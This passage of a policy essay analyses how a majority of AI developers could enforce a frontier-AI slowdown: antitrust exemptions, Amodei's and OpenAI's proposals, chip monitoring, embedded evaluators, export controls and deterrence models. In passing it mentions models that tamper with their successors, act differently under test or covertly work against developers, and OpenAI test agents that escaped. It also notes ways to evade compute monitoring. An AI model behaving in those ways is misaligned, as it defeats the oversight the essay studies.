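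The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already protects some joint research. Courts must judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and companies that lose can owe actual damages instead of triple damages. In the earlier example, they would pay $120 million instead of $360 million. But the act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would help developers study a dangerous model together but would not protect an agreement to stop building similar ones. Felstead suggests that Congress extend the act to cover pauses with a specific safety trigger, a time limit and outside review.

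Congress could also pass a full exemption. A 2015 law already exempts companies that share information about cyber threats, and Felstead proposes something similar for the risks of frontier AI. An exemption for sharing information would not cover a pause, and one for pauses might not cover a boycott. The majority could therefore gain the right to pause without gaining the right to boycott a company that kept going.

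A self-regulatory body might have the power to bind AI companies if the government backed it. Business Today reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning an industry standards body, and that Altman thought they would have to create it without relying on the US government to lead. A purely private body could set standards, but its members would risk a boycott claim if they jointly cut off a company that failed to meet them.

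The securities industry has a stronger arrangement. American brokers who deal with the public must generally belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body under government supervision, which can fine them or bar them from that business by expelling them. A similar body for AI would need a law that made membership compulsory, and it would have to treat holdouts fairly. Federal law gave the New York Stock Exchange a duty to police its members, but the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1963 because it had made them cut their private wires to an outside broker without giving him a hearing.

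The government backing that AI companies received in September was far weaker. The White House accord names no auditors, sets no deadlines and has no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a blog critical of the large developers. The FTC's investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies, disclosed the next day, might affect them more. AI Central describes it as an inquiry into how they disclosed incidents and contained their agents, so it does not appear to target the slowdown.

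European law could cover looser arrangements. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that EU officials can pursue collusion through pricing algorithms without proving a formal agreement, because coordinated behaviour or an exchange of information can be enough. The rules also cover agreements about technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. AI developers, by contrast, would be agreeing to do more for safety, and EU law can permit agreements that bring technical progress and benefit consumers. It is unclear whether the Commission has examined agreements to pace AI development.

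### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI published separate plans for governing the speed of AI development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a law, while OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want shared standards but don't say who would enforce them.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out Amodei's five principles, which would apply only to companies at the frontier:

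- Companies would assess the risks of a new model when they began to train it or use it internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and loss of control. Regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release.
- Companies would admit embedded evaluators.
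- A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it helped to build its successor, although it could do safety work in the meantime. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- An agency would set capability thresholds, and could block any model that crossed one without a matching improvement in safety.

The waiting period is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Suppose a developer needs 120 days to build a successor with its existing models, and a new model would multiply its speed by *k*. If the new model has to wait *w* days before it can help, the successor takes

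*w* + (120 − *w*)/*k* days

| Effect of the new model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work goes twice as fast | 60 days | 67 days | 90 days | 105 days |
| Work goes ten times as fast | 12 days | 25 days | 66 days | 93 days |

The wait matters most when the new model would speed up research the most, but that is also when a company would gain most by ignoring it. If research went ten times faster, that company could build five successors in the time another company, observing a 60-day wait, took to build one. A majority could hardly keep such a rule voluntarily for long. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own, which delays it much less.

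Amodei wants the rules to be compulsory because a single company that disobeyed them could endanger the public. He compares them with the rules for aircraft and medicines. He would let states pass stricter laws, and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the rules.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk assessments but doubts that they would restrain an unwilling company. He writes that xAI or Meta could easily game the reports, and that Anthropic or OpenAI could too. He has the same worry about tests and audits. His objection is weaker against the power to block a model, provided that the regulator is willing to use it.

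Altman and Brockman have a different concern. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They therefore want to limit how much more intelligent than people AI may become, though the limit could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people could still monitor what the model was doing.

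To measure capability, they suggest using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to the *n* words that actually come next, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

If a model assigns two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing at random among four words each time. Lower scores are better, but they are comparable only if every developer uses the same text and counting method. A model can learn new skills without getting much better at predicting ordinary text, so a limit based on perplexity alone could miss a dangerous improvement. OpenAI has begun to publish its progress on this measure, but a holdout could keep its scores secret.

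Under Amodei's law, an American company that refused to cooperate could lose the right to train, use or release its model. Altman and Brockman say that every leading developer should be willing to put human control first, and that shared standards should protect careful companies from a competitive disadvantage, but they don't say what would happen if a competitor declined. Neither plan binds a Chinese developer directly. Amodei would rely on chip export controls, limits on China's remote use of data centres, and international coordination.

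The two plans also differ in their antitrust risk. If developers agreed among themselves to adopt Altman and Brockman's limits, they would be capping how good their products could become, and a court might treat that like a joint pause. Congress could avoid the problem by writing the same limits into a law like Amodei's, which would also bind companies that never agreed to them. Until it does, a developer can ignore both proposals without legal penalty.

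## Whether a holdout can be detected and denied computing power

Under a law like Amodei's, a regulator could act only on breaches it knew about. Developers that had promised one another to slow down would need to know whether the others were doing so. In either case, someone outside a company has to see whether it is training a more capable model, how much it uses its existing models to build new ones, and whether it takes the precautions it promised.

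A large training run is the easiest activity to detect because it occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Internal use of a model is harder to detect because it can take place on the same chips that serve customers. Safety practices, such as watching AI agents for attempts to escape, leave almost no physical trace. Satellites and power data can therefore help detect training runs, but checking internal use or safety practices requires access to a company's records and staff.

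### Watching from outside the company

Power use is hard to hide. An Nvidia H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of large data centres from satellite images of their cooling equipment and from public permits. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an American legal advocacy group, flew a thermal camera over xAI's data centre in Memphis and found 33 gas turbines giving off heat, although the company had applied for permits for 15.

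Satellites help a majority estimate how much a rival could train, but they reveal little about what it is training, because a data centre uses much the same power whether its chips answer customers' questions or train a new model. A developer that accepted slower training could also split a training run among ten sites of 14 megawatts each, none of which would stand out.

A chip registry would record who owns each advanced chip and where it is. No country has a complete one. Inspectors could enforce a registry by checking a random sample of chips. If a developer had secretly moved 1 per cent of its registered chips to another site, an inspector who asked to see 300 chosen at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.95.

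Chips could also help prove where they are. A trusted server sends the chip a message, which the chip signs and returns. The signal can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional location software. The proposed US Chip Security Act would make location checks compulsory for advanced chips that leave the country. According to thezvi, it is one of three chip bills that Amodei supports.

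Inspection fails if inspectors see only what a smuggler has prepared for them. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, though not the company itself, over a scheme to divert servers to China. The prosecutors alleged that the group had set out dummy servers to deceive inspectors. A registry also misses chips that left the country before the registry began and chips from manufacturers that never joined.

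Even a perfect registry wouldn't reveal what the chips were computing. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips save occasional snapshots of the model during training. The developer would later show an inspector the data and code that led from one snapshot to the next, and the inspector could rerun a small part of the training to see whether the results matched. No government is known to have tried this on a frontier training run.

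Cloud companies know how many of their chips each customer uses. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring them to report foreign customers who train powerful models. The department had not finished the rule a year later, when Trump revoked one of the executive orders behind it. A customer could evade such a rule by using a shell company or several providers, and a developer that owns its data centres has no cloud company to report it. Since August 2025 the European Union has required developers to notify it of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but it relies largely on them to report themselves.

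Employees can know about training, internal use and safety practice. If each of 100 people on a secret project has an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87 per cent. With ten people it is only 18 per cent. Here the unilateralist's curse works in the majority's favour, because only one person has to report the project. But the chances are not independent, because a project can hire for loyalty and a government that punishes one informer frightens the others.

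California's law on frontier AI has protected some whistleblowers since January 2026. Former employees can speak more freely, but what they know soon goes out of date. Three people who had worked on safety at OpenAI raised concerns about its evaluator programme after the company fired them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

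### What embedded evaluators can add

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any promise to pace development, and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why that is too late. A misaligned model could do harm inside the company long before release, for example by tampering with its successor. Much of the danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every internal use, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo points out that the trouble at Hugging Face arose during development, long before a final test would take place.

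Anthropic was already letting METR review its risk reports. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey. METR could criticise Anthropic's reasoning, but it had to work mainly from the case the company had made.

In October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They aren't allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can demand narrowly defined redactions, but it can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. METR may question the redactions in public but may not reveal what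 they cover.

Evaluators had to negotiate for those rights. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic's other partners have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

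### What METR found, and what Anthropic removed

A separate METR project at Anthropic, which began before the embedded programme, is the fullest example so far of what inside access can reveal. METR studied internal data and interviewed staff over about 11 weeks. It found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving at about 1.9 times their earlier rate on the company's own version of a capability index, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the AI systems behind the speed-up were unreleased models, three of which had finished training between July and October.

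METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to the use of AI in research. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to detect a holdout with satellites and power data, because a developer's progress had roughly doubled in speed without the faster growth in computing power that an outsider might look for. The models responsible were also not on sale.

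METR also disagreed with Anthropic about a safety threshold. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR also said that the public risk report understated how much development was accelerating. Both findings suggest that evaluators with good access will contradict the company they are evaluating when the evidence warrants it.

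Some of the evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but that figure comes from informal polls and interviews. METR itself had warned in May that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check it. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but it said the public must rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

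His reply points to a conflict between detecting holdouts and denying them the means to catch up. A suspicious rival may learn how to catch up from the same evidence that would convince it. Evaluators could partly solve this by giving a government agency the full evidence and telling everybody else only whether the developer has kept its promise. That would be enough to reassure a conditional cooperator who trusted the evaluator, but probably not a rival state.

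An evaluator also needs a precise promise to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't yet make structured safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape control. These gaps affect some promises more than others. With access to usage records, an evaluator could check whether a new model had stayed out of capability research for 14 days, the wait Anthropic is trying, but nobody could confirm with the same confidence that the model was safe to use on the fifteenth day.

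### The dispute over access at OpenAI

When Altman matched Anthropic's pledge in September, he promised evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI announced its first four assessors two months later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a different task:

- Apollo Research is examining whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months.
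- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It can set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training. OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings.

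Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. Transluce may see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. The public report will therefore leave out the models most likely to be being used to build their successors. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

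Conversations with staff are also restricted. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. They can't publish what they learn from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

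OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It plans a more complete assessment with Transluce in early 2027. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord, which asks for less than Altman's pledge. Zvi Mowshowitz takes that link as a sign that the company is retreating from the pledge. He still welcomes the pilots in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), because nobody forced OpenAI to let outside evaluators in and the chosen groups are credible.

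A four-month study can reveal a pattern of behaviour, but the majority would need something closer to continuous access to catch a violation in time to respond. Companies also choose their own evaluators, and a holdout can decline to invite any. Embedded evaluation therefore mainly helps willing developers reassure one another, unless a law makes it compulsory.

### Who can cut off the chips

A majority that detects a holdout can try to deny it computing power. This approach is promising because few companies make the hardware a frontier developer needs. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the research firm TrendForce estimates that it earned about 70 per cent of all contract chipmaking revenue in 2025. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all the fast memory used with the chips. The Dutch company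 ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits.

Since October 2022, the United States has required licences to sell China advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to export an EUV machine to China. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in its database of AI supercomputers, and China had 15 per cent. The database covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, so these shares are approximate.

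American policy on chip exports has changed often. In April 2025 the government restricted sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier rules, then reversed the decision that summer. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. If members of a majority reopen supply for commercial reasons, the majority has less leverage than one would expect from its market share. Amodei's two other bills address this weakness. The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act would press allied countries to match American controls on chipmaking equipment.

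Smugglers supply some of the chips that the controls block. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Smuggled chips are harder to use for a very large training run, because they reach many buyers in small batches and come without the manufacturer's support.

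A developer can also rent chips in another country. Export controls cover the sale of hardware, but a Chinese company can train a model over the internet in a South-East Asian data centre without importing anything. The US House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access. Rented chips stay under somebody else's control, so a government that knew who the customer was could cut off its access within hours, which it couldn't do with smuggled chips.

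Domestic production is the most lasting way around the controls. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that the company planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chips in 2026. If each had half the computing power of an H100, together they would equal 300,000 H100s. That would be enough for several very large training runs, though Chinese companies also need chips to serve their customers.

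China has more difficulty replacing the machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine, but it had not yet produced a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. Control over the machines may therefore last several years longer than control over any particular generation of chips.

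### How quickly the leverage decays

Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computation. If a training run needs *N* chips today and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, then after *t* years it needs

*N* / *r*ᵗ

The table starts with a run on 100,000 H100s and keeps the run's length and chip type the same. It uses both the threefold annual fall that Scher and colleagues cite and a faster, sixfold fall.

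| Years from now | Threefold fall a year | Sixfold fall a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 chips (140 MW) | 100,000 chips (140 MW) |
| 1 | 33,000 chips (47 MW) | 17,000 chips (23 MW) |
| 2 | 11,000 chips (16 MW) | 2,800 chips (4 MW) |
| 3 | 3,700 chips (5 MW) | 460 chips (0.6 MW) |
| 4 | 1,200 chips (1.7 MW) | 77 chips (0.1 MW) |

Today, 140,000 smuggled chips would barely be enough for one such run. After two years at the slower, threefold rate, they would be enough for 12. The run would fall under the 16-chip limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted after about eight years at the threefold rate, or about five at the sixfold rate. A group could get under the limit sooner by using a tenth of the chips for ten times as long.

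Older evidence fits the slower rate. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, report that OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and that the company Mosaic claimed in 2022 to match its performance for a tenth of the cost. That implies the cost fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year, though this reflects cheaper hardware as well as better methods. METR's findings at Anthropic make a faster rate plausible now, but Anthropic redacted details that might have helped outsiders estimate it. A secret method helps a holdout only after it leaks or someone rediscovers it, so the computing power the best developers need may fall faster than the amount everyone else needs.

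The leaders will meanwhile train larger models, so a holdout with 11,000 chips in two years would match today's frontier, not the frontier of 2028. Bernardi and colleagues argue that rules that apply above a fixed level of capability would cover more and more small developers, and perhaps eventually individual citizens, which they consider impractical and undesirable. They distinguish these from rules for whoever is near the frontier at the time, which could remain practical for longer. But if today's frontier is already dangerous, or the next one will be, a small group could do great harm without catching up with the leaders.

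Open-weight models provide a much faster route. A group with 64 chips that trained its own model would have to wait 6.7 years at the threefold rate, or 4.1 years at the sixfold rate, to repeat the 100,000-chip run. But open-weight models have trailed closed ones by only about four months on average in 2026, and 64 suitable chips are enough to run Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model. If a developer publishes a comparable model on that schedule, the group skips the training and most of the wait. It still couldn't run nearly as many copies as a large company. The four-month lag is also an average on general tests, so it doesn't show when open-weight models will gain a particular dangerous skill.

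### Which holdouts a majority can stop, and for how long

It is already practical to detect a holdout company under the same government as the majority and deny it computing power, because its data centres are known, its suppliers obey the same courts, and a regulator could put evaluators inside it. The legal power to do this is missing, since developers currently admit evaluators by choice and companies that jointly cut off a rival risk a boycott claim. Frontier training should remain visible as long as it requires very large sites, but a company's internal use of its models and its safety practices will stay hidden without people inside the company.

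A majority can only partly detect what a rival state is doing, because satellites show how much computing capacity it has but not how it uses it. Denying that state computing power can only delay it. After four years of export controls, China is only somewhat more than half a year behind. The shortage of EUV machines could hold back Chinese chipmaking until around 2030, but China already has enough chips for large training runs, so the controls cannot guarantee that it stays below a given level of capability. They may still give the majority something to offer in a negotiation.

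A small group can't train a frontier model today because it can't obtain or power 100,000 chips. At the rates in the table, that barrier to matching today's models would largely disappear in about three to eight years. The majority has almost no power over a group that has already downloaded a model, so it has to act before publication, by persuading or compelling the developer to keep the weights private. If that developer is in China, this requires the Chinese government's cooperation, and there may be about four months to act after a closed model first becomes dangerous.

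## How the speed of AI changes the comparison with climate change and ozone

A majority that can detect a holdout still has to act before the race is over. Governments have tried to restrain reluctant countries over the ozone layer, greenhouse gases and nuclear weapons, and people often treat those efforts as models for AI. Diplomats had years or decades for each of them, but they may have much less time with AI.

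### Why people compare AI with climate change

In March 2023, thousands of researchers and technology leaders asked companies to stop training systems stronger than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The philosopher Tim Juvshik argued soon afterwards that good intentions wouldn't be enough, because AI research has the same free-rider problem as climate change. Greenhouse gases and dangerous AI systems both affect countries other than the one that produced them. Juvshik noted that the Paris Agreement on climate change is voluntary and the United Nations cannot enforce it.

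The economist William Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, worked out how strong the temptation is. A country that considers only its own interests ignores the harm its emissions do elsewhere. If it has a share θ of the world economy and suffers the same share of the damage, it will set its carbon price at θ times the level that would be best for the world. Averaged over all countries by size, the carbon price as a fraction of the best level is

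*H* = θ₁² + θ₂² + … + θₙ²

Ten equal countries would set a price at 10 per cent of the best level. With countries at their actual sizes, the figure is about 12 per cent.

AI has fewer important parties, which should help. Five equal developers that each suffered a fifth of the harm would take 20 per cent of the ideal care by the same formula. But extinction cannot be divided this way. A company's directors might ignore the harm to other people, which is nearly all of it, but they would still lose everything they have. That gives them a stronger reason to be careful than any coal-burning country has.

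The stakes are unequal in both climate change and AI. Climate change will hurt some countries much more than others, and cutting emissions costs some countries more. In AI, the largest inequality may be in what a party can win. A developer that races might gain a lasting advantage over everyone else, which is a bigger prize than the cheaper energy a country gets from burning more coal.

Partial success also helps more in climate policy. If countries with 90 per cent of emissions cut theirs to zero, they remove most of the problem even if the others do nothing. In a weakest-link problem, where the least careful developer determines the outcome, nine cautious AI developers out of ten may achieve very little.

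### From a warning to a binding rule

The table gives the time between a prominent scientific warning and the day each treaty took effect. The last column divides that time by four months, a recent estimate of how long AI systems take to double the length of the tasks they can do.

| Treaty | Warning | Adopted or opened for signature | In force | Time from warning | Four-month periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
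| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | 1974 | 1987 | 1989 | 14½ years | 44 |
| Kyoto Protocol (climate) | 1988 | 1997 | 2005 | 17 years | 50 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1945 | 1968 | 1970 | 25 years | 74 |
| Paris Agreement (climate) | 1988 | 2015 | 2016 | 28 years | 85 |

The ozone dates come from the United Nations Environment Programme's *Ozone Timeline*. In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, were damaging the ozone layer. The nuclear warning is the Franck Report of June 1945, in which Manhattan Project scientists predicted an arms race. The climate warning is a 1988 conference in Toronto, but scientists had published estimates of global warming well before that, so the table understates the delay.

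Nor did every treaty bind its members equally. Kyoto set emission targets for richer countries, but Paris lets each country choose its own.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives the four-month estimate and puts the earlier doubling time at seven months. The measure, developed by METR, is how long a person takes to do tasks that an AI system completes successfully in half of its attempts. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours.

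Projecting 44 more doublings would be meaningless, so this comparison uses only the end of the ozone process. After the hard bargaining was over and the Montreal Protocol had been adopted, it took another 15 and a half months to come into force. If task length kept doubling every four months, it would grow from 12 hours to about 176 hours in that time, or more than four working weeks. Danger doesn't rise in proportion to task length, and METR's tests can barely measure the best models. But a rule written for the models of the day could be badly out of date before it took effect.

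In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei makes this argument about domestic law. He compares lawmakers to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. Congress can take several years to act, and in June 2026 Amodei thought that even the steps governments had begun to take were at least a year behind the technology. If task length doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year.

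Acting earlier also has a drawback. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly how the dangers would appear or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real risks. Anthropic had found that requirements in its own safety policy could take up most of the effort yet turn out to matter little. It therefore supported laws that made companies disclose their tests and incidents, and waited until 2026 to ask for binding limits.

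The ozone negotiators partly escaped this dilemma. UNEP's *Vienna Convention at 40* describes a slow start, in which industry challenged Rowland and Molina, estimates of the damage changed from year to year, and opponents used the uncertainty to cast doubt on the whole idea. But in March 1985, 20 countries signed a framework convention, agreeing in principle to act before anyone had proved the harm. British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica two months later. According to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*, governments could respond immediately because the convention had already given UNEP the power to start negotiating controls. Those controls took effect within four years of the discovery.

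Members of the Montreal Protocol can also tighten limits on chemicals it already covers more quickly, through "adjustments" that bind every member without a new round of ratification. The adjustment they agreed in Quito in November 2018 took effect in nearly eight months, while the Kigali Amendment, which added a new group of chemicals and needed ratification, took more than two years. An AI treaty could let a technical body lower its thresholds in the same way, but eight months is almost two AI doublings, so that body would have to work faster than the ozone negotiators did.

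### How quickly a majority must respond

Conditional cooperators deter cheating by threatening to stop holding back. The threat works only if they can carry it out before the race is over.

Suppose two developers each get a payoff of 3 a month while both hold back and 1 a month while both race. A developer that races while the other holds back gets 5. Let δ be the chance that the race continues from one month to the next, and let *k* be the response time, the number of months before the other developer's countermeasures take effect and both race.

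A cheat gets 5 a month for the first *k* months and 1 a month afterwards. Counting each month by the chance that the race lasts that long, its average payoff is

5(1 − δᵏ) + 1 × δᵏ = 5 − 4δᵏ

An honest developer gets 3. Honesty is therefore at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δᵏ, which simplifies to

δᵏ ≥ 0.5

δᵏ is the probability that the race is still going after *k* months, so the threat deters cheating only if the response has at least an even chance of arriving before the race ends.

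| Response time | Highest monthly chance of the race ending | Average length of a race with that chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 2 months |
| 2 months | 29% | 3.4 months |
| 6 months | 11% | 9 months |
| 12 months | 5.6% | 18 months |
| 24 months | 2.8% | 35 months |

A two-month response thus deters cheating in all except the shortest races, but a twelve-month response fails if the race has much more than a one-in-twenty chance of ending each month. Similarly, in the evolutionary models, reciprocity failed in short races and helped in long ones.

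Amodei thinks AI with the abilities of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" is likely if present trends continue for only another year or two. If reaching that level ended the race, and the race lasted 12 months on average, a response would have to take effect within about eight months. If the average were 24 months, it would have to take effect within about 16. These deadlines are less strict than talk of exponential growth might suggest. A government that already had inspectors and legal powers could meet them, but one that had to pass a law after discovering the violation probably couldn't.

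The response time includes every step from the violation to the penalty taking effect. Suppose evaluators need three months to notice and confirm a violation, the other developers need two to agree what to do, and the penalty takes another month to hurt the violator. With this six-month delay, the penalty would deter a cheat only if the monthly chance of the race ending were below 11 per cent. If permanent monitoring cut the first step to one month and a schedule of penalties agreed in advance eliminated the second, the delay would fall to two months and the limit would rise to 29 per cent.

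A lasting lead makes deterrence harder still. The calculation assumes that a cheat falls back to 1 a month once its rival responds. If its lead lets it keep getting *L* instead, the condition becomes

δᵏ ≥ 2 / (5 − *L*)

If *L* is 2, a response that takes twelve months deters cheating only when the chance of the race ending each month is below 3.3 per cent. If *L* reaches 3, the cheat does as well after retaliation as it would have by staying honest, so a response that only restarts the race cannot deter it, however fast it comes.

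The chance of the race ending also probably rises as AI systems take over more of the research. Developers might keep an agreement for a year while the finish seems distant, then abandon it as the finish approaches, when restraint matters most. It is also a strong assumption that the majority would retaliate forever. If it would soon forgive a cheat to avoid prolonging a dangerous race, its threat is weaker and it has to respond even faster.

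### Whether speed could also help

Anthropic acknowledges that countries have built reliable verification for other weapons, such as the missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. But the equipment and trust took decades to build, and Anthropic writes, "We don't have that long."

But speed may make some parts of the problem easier. A major obstacle to climate policy is that the people who pay for emission cuts aren't the ones who benefit most. Nordhaus calls this temporal free riding, since the present generation enjoys cheap energy and leaves the damage to later ones. If AI could cause a catastrophe within a few years, the executives and politicians who decide whether to slow down would suffer from it themselves, so they would have a selfish reason to act if they believed the warning.

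Evidence of danger also arrives faster in AI. Eleven years passed between the hypothesis that CFCs destroy ozone and the discovery of the ozone hole. Only a few months passed between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, a model that could find serious software vulnerabilities on a large scale, and the escape of OpenAI's test agents. Amodei thinks that by June the evidence of danger and a public backlash had opened a "window of opportunity" in which policymakers were unusually willing to act. However, a minor accident won't necessarily come before a fatal one.

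Restraint in AI might also need to last only a short time, whereas countries can't solve the climate problem by giving up coal for a year. Anthropic proposes a slowdown or temporary pause to give safety research and society time to catch up, and expects that it would join one if the other leading developers verifiably did too. Developers would give up much less in a year's delay than under a permanent ban, so more of them might accept it.

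A short agreement is also harder to enforce if everyone knows when it will end. If responding to cheating takes two months, developers can cheat without punishment in the last two months of a 12-month pause. Developers who expect this have less reason to comply in the tenth month, and the same reasoning can weaken compliance in each earlier month, back to the start. Ending the pause when developers have met agreed safety conditions avoids a fixed end date, but someone then has to decide whether they have met them. Anthropic says a credible pause must specify who decides.

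The few frontier AI developers can meet and watch one another more easily than nearly 200 countries can. On balance, the speed of AI seems to hurt a cautious majority unless it has prepared, in which case speed may help. Self-interest and early warnings make people more willing to agree, but inspectors, thresholds and penalties still need to be in place before anyone breaks the agreement.

### What people do when a shared loss threatens them

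Experiments give some idea of how people respond to a warning of this kind. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues put students in 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into the group's common fund. If the fund reached €120 by the end, everyone in the group kept the money they had left. If it fell short, they all lost their remaining money with a probability that the researchers had announced at the start.

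| Probability of losing everything | Groups that reached €120 | Average kept if everyone pays €20 | Average kept if nobody pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €20 | €4 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €20 | €36 |

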